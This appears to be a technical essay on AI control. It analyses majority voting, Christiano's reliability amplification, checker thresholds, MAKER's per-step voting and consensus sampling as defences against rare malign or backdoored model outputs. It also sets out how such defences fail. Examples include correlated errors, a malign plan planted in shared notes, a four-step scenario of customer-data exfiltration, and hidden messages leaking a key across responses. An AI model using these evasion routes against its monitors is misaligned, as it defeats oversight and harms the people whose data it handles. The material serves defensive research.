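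A tester can estimate the benefit of three votes by giving each input to the model just twice. The share of inputs on which both answers fail estimates the average of $\theta^2$. Since θ is between 0 and 1, $3\theta^2-2\theta^3$ is between $\theta^2$ and $3\theta^2$, so the failure rate with three voters is between one and three times the rate of double failures. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) derives bounds for any finite number of votes from the same kind of information, the mean and mean square of the model's chance of success. When malign outputs are rare, double failures are so rare that counting them takes a huge number of trials, which is the difficulty Butler and Finelli found with aircraft software.

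Adding voters can also reduce errors at first and then increase them. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) attributes this to a mix of easy questions, which the model usually gets right, and hard ones, which it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model answers half the questions wrongly 15% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. A single answer is then wrong 37.5% of the time, and a majority of three about 35.4%. But a majority of 101 is wrong about 49% of the time, because it is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

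Recent tests on ordinary errors found little benefit from voting. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four models on legal documents and found that taking the majority answer from three identical requests changed their accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points on 30 test items. Combining requests made under three different conditions raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but on 93 further items the same method made one model about a point less accurate. Voting discards the minority answer, which is sometimes the correct one.

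### When good answers don't match

A payment request has only two possible answers, but a request for a program has many good ones. Three samples might all be sound programs with hardly a line in common, so no version would have a majority. For a maths problem, the operator can ignore the reasoning and vote only on the final number, a method called self-consistency, but a program has no such number. The operator could compare the programs' results on test inputs, but a well-designed back door would do nothing unusual on ordinary inputs.

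*Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) distinguishes agreement between programs from correctness. Wrong answers all agree when only two outputs are possible, but they may scatter when there are more, so the largest group can be right without being a majority. For example, 11 programs might split five, three and three, with the group of five correct. The paper proves that choosing the largest group becomes almost perfectly reliable as the number of programs grows, if each program is right with probability above $1/r$, where $r$ is the number of possible outputs. The proof assumes that programs fail independently, that errors spread evenly over the wrong outputs and that only one output is correct.

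Voting can favour a malign answer in open-ended tasks, because good answers vary widely and malign ones may not. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally likely good answers and a 1% chance of giving one particular malign answer. In 1,000 samples, the malign answer appears about ten times and each good answer about once, so a vote for the most common text would usually choose the malign one.

Christiano gave a simpler example in his 2016 essay on reliability amplification. An agent picks at random among 100 answers, of which 99 are good and one is bad. Each has a 1% chance, so counting samples can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, however many we take. If copies of the agent with good answers have no way to agree with each other, the failure probability can't fall below 1%. Reliability amplification therefore needs agents that can recognise a good answer even when its text differs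 from their own.

### Three agents who talk first

Christiano's scheme gives the agents a chance to do this:

1. The system draws three agents from the same distribution.
2. They discuss the decision, and each proposes an action.
3. Each agent votes for as many of the three proposals as it approves of.
4. The system takes the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie.

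He assumed, as in his definition of ε-close to benign, that each agent is aligned with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and adversarial with probability ε. The outcome depends on how many of the three are adversarial.

| Adversarial agents | Probability | With ε at 1 in 10,000 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(1-\varepsilon)^3$ | 99.97% | An aligned action |
| One | $3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2$ | 3 in 10,000 | Depends on the two aligned agents |
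| Two or three | $3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3$ | 3 in 100 million | The adversaries can win |

Whether the scheme helps depends on the middle row. If the system picked a proposal at random in that case, the adversary would win a third of the time. A third of $3\varepsilon$ is ε, the same risk as with a single agent. Drawing three agents therefore helps only if the aligned agents recognise each other, or each other's good proposals, better than chance.

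Let $q$ be the chance that a lone adversary wins. The total failure probability is then about

$$3q\varepsilon + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

Suppose that aligned agents always approve of good proposals, that each has a 10% chance of being fooled by the bad one, and that the adversary approves only of its own. If the bad proposal fools neither aligned agent, it loses with one vote against two for each good proposal. If it fools one of them, all three proposals tie and it wins a third of the time. If it fools both, it wins outright. If the two agents make their mistakes independently, $q$ is 0.07, and the failure probability drops from 1 in 10,000 to about 2 in 100,000. This is about a fivefold improvement, whereas the majority formula predicts an improvement of more than 3,000-fold.

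For this reason Christiano thought a reduction by a constant factor was more likely than a reduction to the order of $\varepsilon^2$, and he called the $\varepsilon^2$ reduction basically the best case. Making adversarial agents rarer does not make aligned agents better at spotting bad proposals. In the example, an aligned agent could miss only about 1.5 bad proposals in 10,000 if the first term of the formula were to shrink to the size of the second. Aligned agents would probably miss a hidden back door much more often than that.

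Repeating the procedure can still turn a constant-factor reduction into a large one. The system can replace each of the three agents with a group of three, then replace each of those agents in the same way, and so on. If each round cut the failure probability by a factor of five, six rounds would take it from 1 in 10,000 to below 1 in 100 million, using 729 agents for one decision. But later rounds may not work as well as the first, because a trick good enough to fool both aligned agents in one group may well fool every other aligned agent drawn from the same model.

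One of Christiano's two further conditions is that the agents have roughly equal abilities. A superintelligent adversary would probably dominate a discussion with two aligned humans. Even if its own proposal can't win, it can use its vote to decide between the other two. An adversary of ordinary ability does limited damage this way, since the aligned agents can favour the better proposal. A much cleverer one can choose the proposal with a flaw the others can't foresee. Drawing three agents could increase the number of these subtle failures, because an adversary is present in about $3\varepsilon$ of decisions instead of $\varepsilon$.

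Samples from one model have the same underlying ability, so this condition is more plausible for them than for a mixed group. An adversarial sample still has one advantage, which is information about where its flaw is hidden.

The agents also need enough time. Running three copies of an ordinary program takes three times as much computation, but each copy does the same work as before. Here, each agent must also argue and criticise other proposals, so under a fixed deadline it has less time to find a good action itself. Christiano did not know whether anything could make up for this.

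Christiano cared about the lost ability because he wanted to alternate reliability amplification with capability amplification, which builds a stronger agent out of many weaker ones but makes failures more common. Suppose one round of capability amplification adds 3 points of ability and makes failures ten times as common. If reliability amplification can undo that increase while removing only 2 points, the agent gains a point overall. If each round of reliability amplification only halves the failure rate and removes 1 point, undoing the increase takes about 3.3 rounds, and the agent ends up weaker than it started. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some version would produce a net gain.

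### Checkers and a threshold

A system can also judge one output at a time instead of comparing proposals. Watts and Sokol proposed such a scheme in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2024, revised with new experiments in 2026). A generator writes an output, and $n$ checkers each approve or reject it. The checkers are separate random samples from one model, so they don't always agree. If at least $k$ of them approve, the system releases the output. Otherwise the generator writes a new one and the checking starts again.

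Let $b$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are bad, and let $a_g$ and $a_b$ be the chances that one checker approves a good output and a bad one. The chance that a good output gets at least $k$ approvals is

$$p_g = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} a_g^{\,i}(1-a_g)^{n-i},$$

and $p_b$ is the same sum with $a_b$ in place of $a_g$. The share of released outputs that are bad is then

$$F = \frac{b\,p_b}{b\,p_b+(1-b)\,p_g}.$$

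This is lower than $b$ whenever a checker is even slightly more likely to approve a good output than a bad one. The good answers don't have to match each other, or even to be more common than the bad ones. If one check costs $c$ times as much as writing an output, the average cost of each released output is

$$\frac{1+nc}{b\,p_b+(1-b)\,p_g}$$

times the cost of writing one without any checks. The denominator is the chance that an output passes, so the cost rises when the generator has to try many times.

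In their first experiment, Watts and Sokol gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a maths problem and then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's second reply was wrong in 62 of 100 attempts. Checkers using the same model approved 73% of the time when the answer was right and 21% when it was wrong. With six checkers and a threshold of three, wrong answers pass about 11% of the time and right ones about 95%. The formula gives

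$$F \approx \frac{0.62\times 0.106}{0.62\times 0.106+0.38\times 0.950} \approx 15\%.$$

The measured failure rate was 15.6% of 1,000 released answers, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked reply. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals, but their predictions follow from the formula only with a threshold of three.)

In the second experiment, a customer service chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret. One attack got it to reveal something about the password in 11 of 50 attempts, or 22%. With six checkers, 3.2% of the 1,000 released replies did so. Part of this difference is luck, because the generator itself did better in the second run, where 168 of its 1,137 replies (about 15%) were bad. The checkers stopped 136 of the bad replies and wrongly rejected one good reply.

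Both experiments started with very high failure rates. If we apply the first experiment's approval rates to a generator that fails once in 10,000 times, and require five approvals out of six, the failure rate falls to about 1 in 2.6 million, using 5.7 times the compute. More checkers with a suitable threshold would reduce it further. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as compute increases, provided that the output with the highest approval rate is safe.

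They acknowledge that this condition is hard to guarantee because the number of possible outputs is enormous. Their cost estimate also rises when some bad outputs are more convincing than others. If every wrong answer to the maths problem had the same chance of approval, the system could reach a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 50 times the cost of an unchecked reply. Allowing each sampled answer its own approval rate raises this to 109 times. The second estimate rests on only 100 sampled answers, which would probably miss a kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

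A rare failure that the checkers can't detect may even become more common, because each rejection gives the generator another chance to produce it. Suppose the maths model also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a malign output that every checker accepts. If the checkers reject all the ordinary wrong answers, only about 38% of outputs pass, and 1 in 3,800 of those is malign.

### What repeated sampling leaves behind

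These results fit the division of error into bias and variance. In the o4-mini test, Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer, which shrank the variance but not the bias.

A majority vote rounds the average of the samples to one side or the other. This amplifies whatever the model tends to do on that input, which helps if the tendency is safe. If the chance of a malign answer is 1%, the average of many samples stays at 1%, but the majority is almost never malign. If the chance is 60%, the average stays at 60%, but the majority is almost always malign.

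Averaging worked in this test because answering an exam question doesn't change the question. Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging may be impractical for agents whose actions are irreversible. For example, an agent can't send a payment three times and keep the best result. The vote has to be on proposed actions, before any is carried out, and each action then changes the situation for the next vote.

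Even then, voting removes only the failures that vary between samples. Suppose training has taught a purchasing model to favour one supplier at the expense of the model's owner. All three samples will recommend that supplier, so the operator will see a unanimous vote, and three checkers drawn from the same model may find nothing wrong with the choice.

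## Does voting at every step keep a long task safe?

A vote protects one decision, but an agent that builds a website or runs a payroll makes thousands, and each depends on the ones before it. A group could hold a new vote before every action, but Christiano pointed out in his 2016 essay on reliability amplification that the votes could stop protecting the group after the first one.

### Three agents with three plans

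The difficulty arises when an action makes sense only as part of a plan. Suppose three aligned agents have to write a large program. Each works out a sound but different design and proposes a first file. Choosing one agent's file commits the group to that agent's design, which the other two don't have. At the next vote, they can't propose a file that fits, and they can't tell whether the chosen agent's next file follows its design. The result now depends on that agent, even though all three still vote on every file, and if it fails, the others can't take over.

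Christiano's remedy is a shared state. The group must be able to produce a joint version of any plans and notes that one agent could produce in private. The joint version must do the same job, and any member must be able to continue from it. It would also be enough if any two agents could build such a version, as long as the third could arbitrate between them when one of them failed later. In the example, the agents would agree on a written design before anyone wrote a file, and each could then object to a file that did not follow the design.

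The drawback is that every voter now relies on the same document. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which studies where agents fail on long tasks, gives the example of an early data table built without a filter for deleted records. Every later analysis reuses the table, so all the results come out too high. Three agents voting on each later analysis would all start from the faulty table and could easily agree on the same inflated number.

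Christiano needed reliability amplification because capability amplification makes failures more common with each round. If each round combines ten agents, any of which can spoil the result, an agent that starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure has about a 10% chance after eight rounds and 63% after nine. He thought that if reliability amplification did not work well, cascading failures could make it unworkable to compose a powerful aligned agent from weak ones.

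### A million moves

The fullest test of voting at every step uses a task whose plan is known from the start. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tests a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves. Language models that write out the whole solution in one go usually succeed with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate collapses with more.

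MAKER calls GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model, separately for every move. Each call includes the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a fixed recipe for choosing the next move. The recipe is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it in place. The model returns its move and the new position, and the next call starts from that position.

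This is the simplest way to meet Christiano's condition. The recipe and the position contain everything needed to continue, so no call depends on a plan that the other calls lack, and a fresh sample can take over at any move.

For each move, the system samples answers until one of them has $k$ more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if the move and the new position match exactly, so the vote also catches mistakes in copying out the position. The system discards any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Meyerson and colleagues had noticed that a model tends to repeat itself once its reasoning goes wrong. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short answers, but about 1 in 10 for those above roughly 700 tokens.

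### Why a lead of k works

Suppose each vote independently goes to the right answer with probability $p$ and to one particular wrong answer with probability $1-p$. A single wrong answer is the worst case, because errors spread over several answers are easier to outvote.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends when the right answer gets $k$ votes ahead. If it contains $n$ wrong votes, it contains $n+k$ right ones, so its probability is $p^{\,n+k}(1-p)^n$. Now swap every vote in it. The result is a sequence that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead, and its probability is $(1-p)^{n+k}p^{\,n}$. The first sequence is more likely than its mirror image by a factor of

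$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k,$$

whatever $n$ is. Every sequence that the right answer wins has exactly one such mirror image, so the total probabilities of the two outcomes have the same ratio. One side or the other wins eventually, so the two totals add up to 1, and

$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{p^k}{p^k+(1-p)^k}.$$

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and $k=3$, the wrong answer wins a vote with probability $(0.001/0.999)^3$, or about one in a billion. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of at least one wrong decision is about 0.1%. With $k=2$, that chance would be 65%. A system that took the first answer every time would make about 1,050 mistakes.

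Nearly all the votes agree, so with $k=3$ the system needs just over three votes per move on average. At this error rate, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong decision about 1,000 times rarer, so a task 1,000 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger. The required $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps $s$, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \log s$. The system can draw the votes for one step in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to $s$.

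The same formula applies to malign outputs only if the failures are independent and the votes can be compared. Under those conditions, a model with a per-step failure probability ε of 1 in 10,000, using votes that require a lead of two, would make a malign decision once in 100 million steps. The risk over a million steps would then be 1%.

Answers are more likely to match when each call covers only a few moves. If each call produced 1,000 moves with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per move, only 37% of answers would be entirely correct. With 10,000 moves per call, only about 1 in 22,000 would be, and two answers would hardly ever match. Meyerson and colleagues find that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

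### How much the result proves

With $k=3$, MAKER solved the puzzle without a wrong move. By the $3/N$ rule, a million correct decisions only show that the failure rate after voting is below about 3 in a million, which isn't enough to confirm the figure of one in a billion.

There were also signs that the errors were not fully independent. Before the main run, Meyerson and colleagues had collected two separate answers to each of 10,000 random moves and found no move with two wrong answers. This was a weak test, because at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, independent errors would have produced only 0.01 such moves on average. Even if double errors had been 30 times as common, the test would probably have found none.

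The main run was more informative. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, they found many more double errors. Discarding these answers instead removed some of the excess.

Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of one peg, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto that peg. These answers listed the new position in two different ways, so votes for the same mistake were split between two candidates. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew extra samples. But if most samples had misread the peg in the same way, voting would have selected the wrong move.

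Towers of Hanoi seems to be a favourable case for voting, which is good at removing small random errors. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a variant with ten disks and shuffled labels, and found that their failures were consistent with such errors building up.

### A shorter puzzle that defeats the vote

In a follow-up, *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that the method fails on a much shorter task. In this puzzle, called Checkers Jumping, two blocks of $n$ pieces swap places along a line. It takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves, or 195 for $n=13$. As in MAKER, they gave the model the solution strategy, made a separate call for each move and repeated the call until one answer led by three votes.

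On Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping it made almost no errors on most moves, but from $n=12$ upward it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Extra votes make an error on such a move more likely. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when voting stops at a lead of three, and 1.7% of the time when it stops at a lead of ten. Each call receives only the current position, so later steps can't repair the mistake, and one hard move is enough to make the run fail.

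Pushkin and Abbé propose looking further ahead when the votes on a move disagree. The model then writes out the next eight moves from the current or previous position, and the system votes on the disputed move using these longer answers. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs, while single-move voting failed at that size.

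But the system looks ahead only when the first votes disagree. It accepts a unanimous answer immediately, so an error that all the samples share never triggers the extra check.

Steps may also be too small, because every handover between calls can lose or distort information. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs this loss against the benefit of giving each call less to read. In one of its worked cases, where handovers are fairly unreliable, handing over after every step never beats leaving the task undivided, even at 2,000 steps. Handing over after every five steps first beats leaving it undivided when the task is nine steps long.

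### Tasks without a recipe

Meyerson and colleagues also tried a task in which the system had to find the steps itself. Some agents propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, and others vote on the proposals, until the parts are simple enough to solve. Agents then vote on how to combine the answers. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that involved multiplying two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This extends the method, though multiplication still has one right answer.

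Evidence from more open-ended work supports dividing tasks up, but has little bearing on voting. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that operates a phone using separate agents to plan, decide and act. On a set of 90 tasks, giving all three jobs to one agent lowered the success rate by 26 percentage points. On short tasks that used a single screen, the division made no significant difference. The system checks its actions with ordinary code. For instance, after an agent types text into a field, the code reads it back.

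Correcting individual steps may also leave the whole task wrong. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined tasks in which agents made at least one error while building financial models in spreadsheets. MiniMax M2.5 fixed an error in 47% of these tasks but produced a fully correct spreadsheet in only 9%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fixed an error in 50% and produced a fully correct spreadsheet in 45%. By the time MiniMax's agent had fixed an error, the rest of its work had usually gone too far wrong.

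### From wrong moves to malign ones

MAKER's voting relied on several conditions that are missing when the danger is a malign output. Every move in the puzzle has one right answer, so simple software can compare the votes. The researchers also knew that answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample of moves and calculate how large a lead the winning move needed. An operator worried about hidden back doors has no known right answers to check against and doesn't know ε.

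Discarding suspect answers would probably also help much less. Long, badly formatted answers are a sign of confusion, but a malign output is competent by definition, and a short answer that passes every format check can still contain a back door.

Meyerson and colleagues argue that small steps should make AI systems safer. Each call receives little information and controls very little, so people can more easily audit it and limit its effects, and several agents working separately on the same step have less opportunity to collude. This seems right for a single malign output, since a call that receives only the positions of some disks can't organise a theft. In most real work, though, some part of the system needs enough information to write the plan, and an agent given only its own step can't judge what the whole plan would lead to.

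### Harm spread over several steps

Imagine an agent that looks after a company's servers. Over a week it takes four actions, among thousands of others:

1. It creates an account for running backups.
2. It gives the account access to the customer database.
3. It adds an outside storage service to the list of permitted addresses.
4. It schedules a nightly copy to that service.

A careful administrator might approve any one of these actions, since companies keep backups off-site. But if the storage belongs to a thief, the four actions together hand over the customer data. Three aligned agents that vote on each action separately could approve all four unanimously.

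Four separate bad draws, at 1 in 10,000 each, would produce such a sequence only about once in $10^{16}$ attempts, even without a vote. But one malign draw is enough if it can put the plan into the notes that all the agents share. The entry might only say that backups should go to a certain address from Friday. Because agents use these notes to take over tasks from each other, aligned agents would then carry out the rest of the plan, and voters would correctly judge that each later action followed it.

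Voting on the plan helps only if aligned agents can recognise a bad plan better than by chance. Otherwise each plan still carries the same risk, ε, as a single decision. If the system revises its plan 100 times during a long task and ε is 1 in 10,000, the chance that it adopts a harmful plan at some point is about 1%. Requiring a larger lead in the votes on single actions doesn't reduce this risk.

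A reviewer could look at several actions together. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses systems in which some agents check whether groups of claims, such as the steps of a proof, fit together. Its theory predicts when such checks can settle claims that individual agents have left open. However, the theory assumes that a check may go missing but never returns a wrong result, and it leaves out correlated failures and confidently wrong messages, such as a malign plan with a plausible justification.

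The number of possible combinations is another obstacle. A million actions contain about $4\times10^{22}$ groups of four, so no reviewer can examine them all. Checking the state of the whole system after each change is more practical. In the server example, a program could list every outside address that can receive customer data and compare the list with one that a person has approved. It would raise an alarm at the fourth action at the latest, without having to identify which earlier actions belonged to the plan. But this works only if someone has anticipated that particular harm and written a check for it.

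## What can several models guarantee if some of them are unsafe?

A check written in advance can catch an unapproved address, but some malign outputs show no sign that a check could detect. A program can contain a back door that looks like ordinary code, and a picture of a cat can carry a secret message. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) cites proofs that no inspector, however intelligent, can reliably detect such hidden content by examining the output. The paper's method, consensus sampling, instead compares the probabilities that several different models assign to the output.

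Suppose model A writes a program, and model B would have written the same program with about the same probability. Releasing it is then about as safe as using model B, even if model A is malign. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) pointed out that people can't check each other this way. Nobody can say how likely they would have been to draw a particular picture of a cat, but software can calculate the probability of a language model's output by multiplying its token probabilities.

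The method discards answers that only one model would give, however good they are. Kalai and colleagues think this is unavoidable, because the only model to give a brilliant answer could also be the malign one.

### The algorithm

The operator supplies $k$ models and chooses two numbers. One is $s$, the number of models assumed to be safe, though nobody needs to know which ones they are. The other is $R$, the largest number of rounds. For a fixed input, let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives output $y$, and let $p_{(1)}(y)$ be the smallest of these $k$ probabilities, $p_{(2)}(y)$ the second smallest, and so on. Each round has four steps:

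1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
3. Release $y$ with probability
$$a(y) = \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)},$$
which is the mean of the $s$ smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all $k$.
4. Otherwise discard $y$ and start the next round. After $R$ rounds without a release, abstain.

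The ratio is 1 if all the models give $y$ the same probability, and close to zero if one model gives it a high probability and the others almost none. If the operator sets $s = k$, the ratio is always 1 and the algorithm releases the first output from a random model. Smaller values of $s$ make the algorithm stricter.

### Why the guarantee holds

Let $U$ be the set of malign outputs. Nobody has to list its members or be able to recognise them.

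A round releases a particular output $y$ if it draws $y$ and then accepts it. The chance of drawing $y$ is the mean of all $k$ probabilities, because the algorithm picks a model at random. Multiplying this by the acceptance ratio cancels the denominator, so the chance that a round releases $y$ is

$$g(y) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y).$$

Now take any $s$ of the models. The mean of their probabilities for $y$ can't be lower than the mean of the $s$ smallest. If we add this up over every output in $U$, the chance that a round releases something malign is at most the average risk of those $s$ models. This is true whichever $s$ models we take, so it is true of the safest $s$. There are at most $R$ rounds, so

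$$\Pr[\text{release from } U] \;\le\; R \times \text{(average risk of the safest } s \text{ models)}.$$

The proof doesn't assume that the models fail independently, and it puts no limit on what the unsafe ones do. It applies to each input separately, so the safest models can differ from one input to the next. Suppose each of three models always fails on its own odd phrase, and only then. With $s = 2$, nothing malign gets through, because on any given input at least two models are safe. An attacker would have to plant the same back door in at least two of the three models.

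Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that works on one current model often works on many others. The guarantee gives no protection when every model fails on the same input.

### Two models, one of them unsafe

Suppose an operator has two models and assumes that at least one is safe, so $k = 2$ and $s = 1$. On some input, each model gives one of three answers, two good and one malign. Model 1 gives the malign answer one time in 100, and model 2 gives it one time in a million.

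| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Drawn in a round | Accepted if drawn | Released in a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer A | 69% | 40% | 54.5% | 73% | 40% |
| Good answer B | 30% | 60% | 45% | 67% | 30% |
| Malign answer | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |

The last column gives the smaller of the two models' probabilities. A round draws the malign answer about once in 200 times and accepts it in only about one in 5,000 of those cases, so one round in a million releases it. Overall, 70% of rounds release an answer.

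That 70% is the overlap between the models. For two models, the overlap equals 1 minus the total variation distance (0.3 here). With ten rounds, the algorithm abstains only if it rejects the draw in every round, which has probability $0.3^{10}$, or about 6 in a million.

The guarantee limits the risk over ten rounds to 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. The true risk is lower, because a second round takes place only 30% of the time, a third only 9%, and so on:

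$$10^{-6} \times (1 + 0.3 + 0.3^2 + \dots + 0.3^9) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-6}.$$

An operator who used model 2 alone would do slightly better, getting a malign answer once in a million times, but the operator doesn't know which model is safer. Picking a model at random would give a malign answer once in 200 times.

In general, let $Z$ be the chance that a round releases an output. Over $R$ rounds, the algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$. Its risk is at most $1/Z$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, however many rounds it runs. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same models has both a lower chance of abstaining and a better worst-case guarantee.

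### How rare the harm must already be

The guarantee multiplies the safe models' risk, so it is useful only if that risk is tiny. Kalai's example is jailbreaks, which succeed perhaps 5% of the time on current models. Ten rounds would raise the bound to 50%, which is too high to be useful. He thinks the guarantee is more useful against hidden back doors and secret messages, which an aligned model should be extraordinarily unlikely to produce by accident.

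The bound applies to a single response, but risk accumulates over a long task. With ten rounds allowed at each step, the bound guarantees at most a 1% chance of any malign output in a million steps only if the safe models' average risk is below 1 in a billion per step. If the overlap is 0.7 at every step, the exact formula relaxes this limit to about 1 in 143 million.

The same argument limits how much secret information an unsafe model can pass on. Kalai and colleagues show that whatever the unsafe models do, the effect is the same as choosing one of $R$ outputs drawn from the safe models, or none. A choice among $R+1$ options carries at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits, or about 3.5 bits for ten rounds ($R=10$). One response can't reveal a 128-bit encryption key, but about 37 responses could in the worst case.

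### Consensus sampling and voting

Consensus sampling does not make a bad output rarer when every model gives it the same small probability. Suppose three models decide on payments, and each approves a theft once in 10,000 times. Because their probabilities are identical, the algorithm releases its first draw and still approves a theft once in 10,000 times. A majority vote with independent draws would approve one only 3 times in 100 million. Voting can reduce the failure rate far below that of the best model because it fails only if two draws are bad, whereas consensus sampling can fail on a single bad draw if the other models also give that output enough probability.

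The difference between majority voting and consensus sampling disappears when one of the three models is malign. If that model always approves the theft, a majority vote fails whenever either of the others errs, which is about 2 in 10,000 times. With $s = 2$, a round of consensus sampling approves the theft once in 10,000 times, rejects it about half the time, and otherwise reaches no decision, so about 2 in 10,000 of its decisions are also malign. With ten rounds, it abstains in about 1 in 1,000 cases.

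For a decision with only two possible answers, voting does at least as well as consensus sampling and doesn't need the models' probabilities. Consensus sampling works better for open-ended outputs such as programs, where good answers rarely match, because it only requires that the other models would have written the sampled program with a similar probability.

Neither method helps with Christiano's agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, because all 100 have the same probability.

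### Why the models may not overlap

With $s = 1$, a hostile model can force the algorithm to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the other models would write. A larger $s$ can prevent this if most of the models are safe. Suppose two of three models are safe and $s = 2$. For any output, only the hostile model can assign a probability below the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. The second smallest of the three probabilities is therefore at least as high as the lower safe one, and the mean of the two smallest is at least half the lower safe one. If the safe models overlap by 20%, each round has at least a 10% chance of releasing an output, whatever the hostile model does. After 44 rounds, the chance of abstaining is below 1%.

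For long texts, an overlap of 20% may be optimistic. Suppose a text has 500 places where two words would work equally well. One model chooses the first word 60% of the time and the other chooses it 40% of the time, independently at each place. The overlap at one place is 80%, but over the whole text it falls below 1 in 100,000. Even if both models are safe, the algorithm would need hundreds of thousands of rounds to release anything reliably, which would weaken the guarantee by the same factor.

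Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that overlap can shrink exponentially as the output gets longer, but they see some reason for hope. A good model given the opening of a text will probably continue in the same style, even if it would rarely have chosen that style itself. If the first choice in the example settled the other 499, the overlap would stay at 80%.

The evidence so far is discouraging. In experiments by Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), whose work inspired the method, models overlapped very little even when their training methods were identical. To stop generative models from reproducing copyrighted works, they trained separate models on separate parts of the data, so that a given work would influence only one of them, and released only outputs on which the models agreed. Kalai and colleagues describe one of the algorithms from that work as analogous to consensus sampling with $s =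 1$.

The operator can increase the overlap by asking for short or tightly constrained outputs, such as a chemical formula. Large models can also supply brief hints to a small trusted model, which writes the answer, so all the candidates are in the small model's style. Kalai and colleagues also suggest multiplying the acceptance ratio by $2^L$, up to a maximum of 1. With $L = 10$, the algorithm abstains much less often, but the bound on its risk is 1,024 times higher. They justify this by arguing that a hostile model without access to the safe models' probabilities may do much less damage than the worst case allows.

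Whatever the overlap, the proof does not apply if a hostile model's owner can report false probabilities. The operator can avoid this by running all the models on its own computers, but many of the most capable models are available only through their developers' servers.

### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be practical, and proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. The first $R$ rounds are the same, except that the algorithm keeps each rejected output and its acceptance ratio. If every round fails, it enters a "trace phase":

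1. It takes the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance ratios, up to $s$ of them.
2. For each one, it adds up the $n-s$ largest probabilities that the models gave to it, where $n$ is the number of models.
3. It releases the output with the largest sum.

The trace phase is meant to counter unsafe models that collude by giving very low probabilities to good answers. Those low values pull down the acceptance ratio of every good answer, but they don't affect a sum of the largest values. But a malign model can also supply one of the largest values by giving a malign output a very high probability.

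Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. The two safe models write sound programs but never the same one, because the operator has cut off their unlikely tokens. The third model always writes the same malign program. Every acceptance ratio is zero, so consensus sampling always abstains. In the reliable version, all the rejected programs tie. If the algorithm breaks the tie at random and keeps two, at least one is malign in 5 out of 9 cases. The algorithm then releases the malign program, because its largest probability is 1 and any sound program's is tiny. Picking a model at random would release it in only 3 out of 9 cases.

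The paper proves that the risk of the new algorithm is at most

$$R \times \mu + (1-Z)^R \times \rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho$ is the chance that the trace phase releases something unsafe. It then treats the second term as negligible because $(1-Z)^R$ shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows. For a given $R$, though, this is exactly the probability that ordinary consensus sampling would abstain. In the paper's own experiments, that happened in 72% to 83% of cases, so the bound on the total risk there is not much lower than $\rho$ itself.

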